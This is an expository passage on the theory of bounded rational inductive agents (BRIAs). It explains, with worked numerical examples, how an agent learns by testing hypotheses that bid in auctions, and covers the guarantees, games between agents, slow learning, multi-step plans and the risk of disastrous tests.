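Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a bet like Savage's. In round $t$, the agent can take a sure payoff $x_t$ or bet on the $2^t$-th binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. By round 333, the digit is beyond the $10^{100}$-th place. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it should bet when $x_t$ is below ½ and take the sure payoff when it is above.

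Suppose the sure payoff alternates between 0.3 and 0.6.

1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payoff and promises exactly $x_t$. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least $x_t$ from some round on, and its average reward at least 0.45. It could achieve this by always taking the sure payoff.
2. Another hypothesis recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49. The tests pay 0.5 on average, because the agent can't pick out rounds with unusually many 0s. The record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true of every other promise below ½.
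3. The estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 in rounds where the sure payoff is 0.3, and be at least 0.6 in the others. This makes 0.55 on average, and an agent that does not overestimate has to earn it. It can do so only by choosing correctly in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The promise in step 2 has to be slightly below ½. If it were exactly ½, the record would rise and fall at random, and the agent could reject the hypothesis only when the record reached a new low.

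### The adversarial offer

In the simplified adversarial offer, a safe option pays ½. A contrary option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this problem, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a logically omniscient agent chooses deterministically and always takes the option it knows to be better. It also knows what its program will choose. If the program chooses the safe option, the agent knows the contrary option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If the program chooses the contrary option, the agent knows this option is worth nothing, so it takes the safe one. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

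A BRIA that faces the offer in every round gets nothing whenever it takes the contrary option. When a hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises ½, that reward always follows, so the agent's average reward must reach ½. It therefore takes the safe option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If a hypothesis recommends the contrary option and promises 1, its record falls by 1 with every test. The agent never needs to know what the contrary option would have yielded in a round when it took the safe one.

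Bandit theorists often require an agent to have low regret, meaning that it earns nearly as much as the best of some set of rules would have earned in the same rounds. An agent that takes the safe option 1,000 times earns 500. By this measure its regret is 500, because the contrary option offered a total of 1,000 in those rounds, although no deterministic agent could have earned more than 500. An agent can have low regret here only if it randomises in a way the environment can't predict.

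Low regret can also mean low reward. In the version of Newcomb's problem that Oesterheld and colleagues use, one option is worth $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of choosing it, and the other is worth $\tfrac p4$ more. The agent's expected reward is

$$\frac14+\frac p2+(1-p)\,\frac p4,$$

which rises from ¼ at $p=0$ to ¾ at $p=1$. Its regret is $p^2/4$, which is lowest at $p=0$, so an agent that minimises regret learns to earn ¼. A deterministic BRIA receives ¾ whenever it takes the first option, so it learns to take it. It doesn't have to settle the dispute between the physical and logical views of Newcomb's problem.

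### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. It gives every hypothesis an account of play money and holds an auction in each round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
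4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 0.6 and always delivers it. Another promises 1 but delivers 0.3, and starts with 1.9 in its account. The second wins two auctions and loses 0.7 each time, which leaves it with 0.5. It then can't outbid the first hypothesis until its allowances bring its balance back above 0.6.

If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, it must have been too poor to bid its full promise. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so one that stays poor must have lost an unlimited amount in its tests, as coverage requires. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowances, because no account can go below zero. The allowances per round must therefore shrink towards zero on average. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, the $i$-th hypothesis receives $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. Over the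 first million rounds, all the hypotheses together receive about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

Every choice this agent makes tests the winning hypothesis. It has no separate rounds for exploration, unlike designs that force an agent to take each action occasionally.

The auction takes little computing beyond what the hypotheses need. If their running time in round $t$ grows no faster than $g(t)$, the agent's grows no faster than $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ can be any quickly computable function that goes to infinity, however slowly. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasted this with the logical induction algorithm, which has to search for consistent prices for many statements at once. However, the agent saves time by considering few hypotheses at a time. If $q(t) = \log_2 \log_2 t$, then $q(t)$ is still below 5 in the billionth round, and the agent has considered at most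 a handful of hypotheses by then.

The agent must be at least somewhat harder to compute than its hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test this hypothesis and so could not cover it. A BRIA, like AIXI, is therefore not among its own hypotheses, but the BRIA's guarantees do not depend on a grain of truth.

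### Guarantees for sure and random payoffs

Suppose that in every round the agent can quickly calculate a number $L_t$ and identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a BRIA's average reward is then at least the average of $L_t$. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of $L_t$. The agent can't reject this hypothesis forever because the hypothesis's record never falls below zero. So nobody can keep extracting money from a BRIA that could always decline and take a sure payoff instead.

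A similar guarantee covers random rewards. If an option's rewards are independent draws with averages that the agent can quickly calculate, a BRIA does at least as well as those averages in the long run, with probability 1. The same holds for rewards that aren't truly random, such as ones based on the digits of pi, as long as no sufficiently fast method can pick out in advance a group of rounds whose average is different.

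An agent that drops the promises and repeats whatever has brought high rewards can end up favoring the worse rule, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. Suppose the agent receives whichever number it picks, and the choice alternates between {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9}. One rule always picks the larger number, but the agent tests it only on the first pair, where it earns 0.4. Another rule picks 0.6 from the second pair, and the agent tests it only there. The second rule has the better average, although the first would have earned 0.9 in the same rounds. If the first rule promises 0.4 from the first pair and 0.9 from the second, it keeps every promise it makes, so the agent must come to expect at least 0.9 from the second pair. Choosing at random which rule to test would also solve the problem, as random assignment does in clinical trials, but only if the random choices are independent of the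 rewards.

### Games between testing agents

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, similar to those for repeated games, for two BRIAs that learn to play a game against each other. In the long run, each player receives at least the most it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Conversely, for any combination of moves, or mixture of combinations, that gives both players more than that on average, some pair of BRIAs will come arbitrarily close to playing it.

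In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, defecting guarantees each player 1. (Dividing all the payoffs by 3 puts them between 0 and 1.) Two BRIAs can therefore settle on cooperation, even though each cares only about the current round. But they can also settle on a mixture that gives each barely more than 1, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome occurs.

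In the proof, both agents play the intended combination in most rounds. In a small random share of rounds, one agent tests its hypotheses while the other makes the move that is worst for the tester. If a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 3, the agent tests it only against a defector. Defecting then earns 1, and the hypothesis builds up a bad record, even though defecting might have earned 3 in an ordinary round. So a test in the theory's sense need not be fair. Similarly, an agent could justify avoiding procedure B by testing it only in fog, if none of its hypotheses could predict the fog.

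Exact copies can cooperate without rigged tests, because whenever one cooperates, so does the other. A hypothesis that recommends cooperation and predicts a payoff of 2 is then right every time the copies follow it. Two identical BRIAs that expect 1 from defecting would therefore have to try cooperating, unlike the embedded Bayesian copies, which defected forever.

It is less clear what happens when the agents are merely similar. Oesterheld told Filan that hypotheses might lead the two agents to defect at different times, perhaps by reacting to an irrelevant detail that each agent sees differently, which would break up the cooperation. In his experiments, which used relatively simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He was unsure whether they would cooperate without careful adjustment.

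*Infra-Bayesian haggling* offers a rival account of such games for agents designed to learn even when none of their hypotheses fully describes the world. It argues that two such agents playing a repeated game typically reach an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. This would rule out many of the outcomes that the folk theorem allows. The argument is still an informal sketch in a toy model without random hypotheses.

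### How long the long run is

A BRIA can make any finite number of bad choices, and in the long run its bad choices become rarer but don't stop entirely. Oesterheld said in the interview that an agent betting on coin flips would still occasionally give an absurd price, no matter how long it had been learning.

The example allowances show how slow the learning can be. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list earns and bids 0.6 in every round, while all the others promise more. Each of the others needs more than 0.6 in its account before the agent tests it. The second hypothesis reaches that amount after about 6 rounds, the third after about 120, the fourth after about 8,300 and the fifth after about 1.8 million. The tenth needs about $6\times10^{25}$ rounds, even if it is the best procedure available.

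Larger allowances shorten the wait. If the $i$-th hypothesis receives $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ in round $n$, the tenth gets its first test after about 940 rounds. But the total paid out over a million rounds rises from about 24 to about 3,300, and bad hypotheses can spend much of this on winning auctions. Both schedules satisfy the theory, which doesn't rank them.

The theory therefore offers little guidance on a decision that comes up only once. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and argue that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. An older approach, from Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is to look for the program that would do best on a given machine, instead of the best action. A designer who found that program would not need the agent to learn by trial. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that such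 programs are generally hard to design, and that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent.

### Plans that take several steps

A BRIA also ignores the effect of its choices on later rounds. Suppose taking a blue box gives a reward of 1 but makes every option give nothing for the next 1,000 rounds, while another option gives 0.6 every round if the agent never takes the blue box. When a hypothesis recommends the blue box and promises 1, the agent receives that reward, so it learns to take the box. It then receives a total of 1 every 1,001 rounds, when it could have received about 600 over the same period.

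One remedy is to treat a whole plan as a single option, if the task restarts after a fixed number of steps. Another, which Oesterheld suggested in the interview but had not analysed in detail, is to have hypotheses promise the total of discounted future rewards. Each winner would then collect the rewards as they arrive. But another hypothesis might win an auction in the middle of the plan and do something else. If the chance of this is 1% at each step, a 50-step plan has only a $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, chance of running to the end. If an unfinished plan is worth nothing, a hypothesis can promise only 0.61 for a plan that would bring 1 if completed.

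*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes markets that divide a plan among several bidders. The highest bidder at each step buys the right to act from the previous owner, collects any reward from its action, and then sells the right to the next bidder. A bidder that makes useful preparations can earn money even if the reward comes later, because the next bidder will pay more. The paper cites BRIAs as a related model of bounded rationality, and traces the resale of the right to act back to Holland's "bucket brigade", an early learning method for systems of rules.

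Resale can misdirect the payments. Suppose a plan will bring 0.9 if a coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails, so it is worth 0.6 on average. Its owner can't see the coin and values the plan at 0.6. A rival that can see the coin can buy the plan for just over 0.6 on heads and collect 0.9, and leave the owner with 0.3 on tails. The owner then receives only about 0.45 on average, so it would lose money on average by bidding more than that at the start. If another plan is worth 0.5, the agent will take that one instead. Competition among several rivals that can see the coin would solve this by driving the price up to 0.9 on heads. Letting owners refuse to sell would also stop the rival, but an owner with a poor plan could then keep better ones out.

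*Economy of Minds* (2026) applies similar payments to agents made from language models, each with a fixed bid. According to its analysis, if a situation keeps recurring, agents that bid too much in it eventually go bankrupt, and the highest remaining bid comes close to the value of the best available specialist. A BRIA's guarantees do not require the same situation to recur, but they cover only one step at a time.

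### When one test is too many

Decision markets, like the auction, sometimes require following unpromising advice. In these markets, experts forecast what each option would lead to, and someone uses the forecasts to choose. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that nobody can properly score forecasts about the options not chosen, so to give the experts the right incentives, the person choosing must sometimes take an option with a worse forecast.

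A logical inductor can try out a new trader with almost no risk, because a trader with little money hardly moves the prices. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent that has to make decisions can't test a hypothesis this gradually. The agent either does what the hypothesis recommends or doesn't, and if the hypothesis is disastrous, the agent will occasionally make the disastrous choice.

Suppose the agent expects 0.6 from A, and a hypothesis recommends crossing the frozen lake. If the hypothesis promises 0.61 in every round, the agent must test it, unless the agent comes to expect at least that much from something else. If the ice breaks, every later reward is 0. The agent soon learns to expect 0 and keeps rejecting hypotheses that promise more, because their records keep getting worse. It therefore still counts as a BRIA, just as an agent that has fallen into a trap can still count as asymptotically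 optimal.

A hypothesis that recommends staying off the lake can't prevent the test, because it can only promise a reward for its own recommendation. The designer could remove crossing the lake from the agent's options, or leave out every hypothesis that recommends it. But the theory takes the options and hypotheses as given, so the designer would need some other way to know that the ice is thin.
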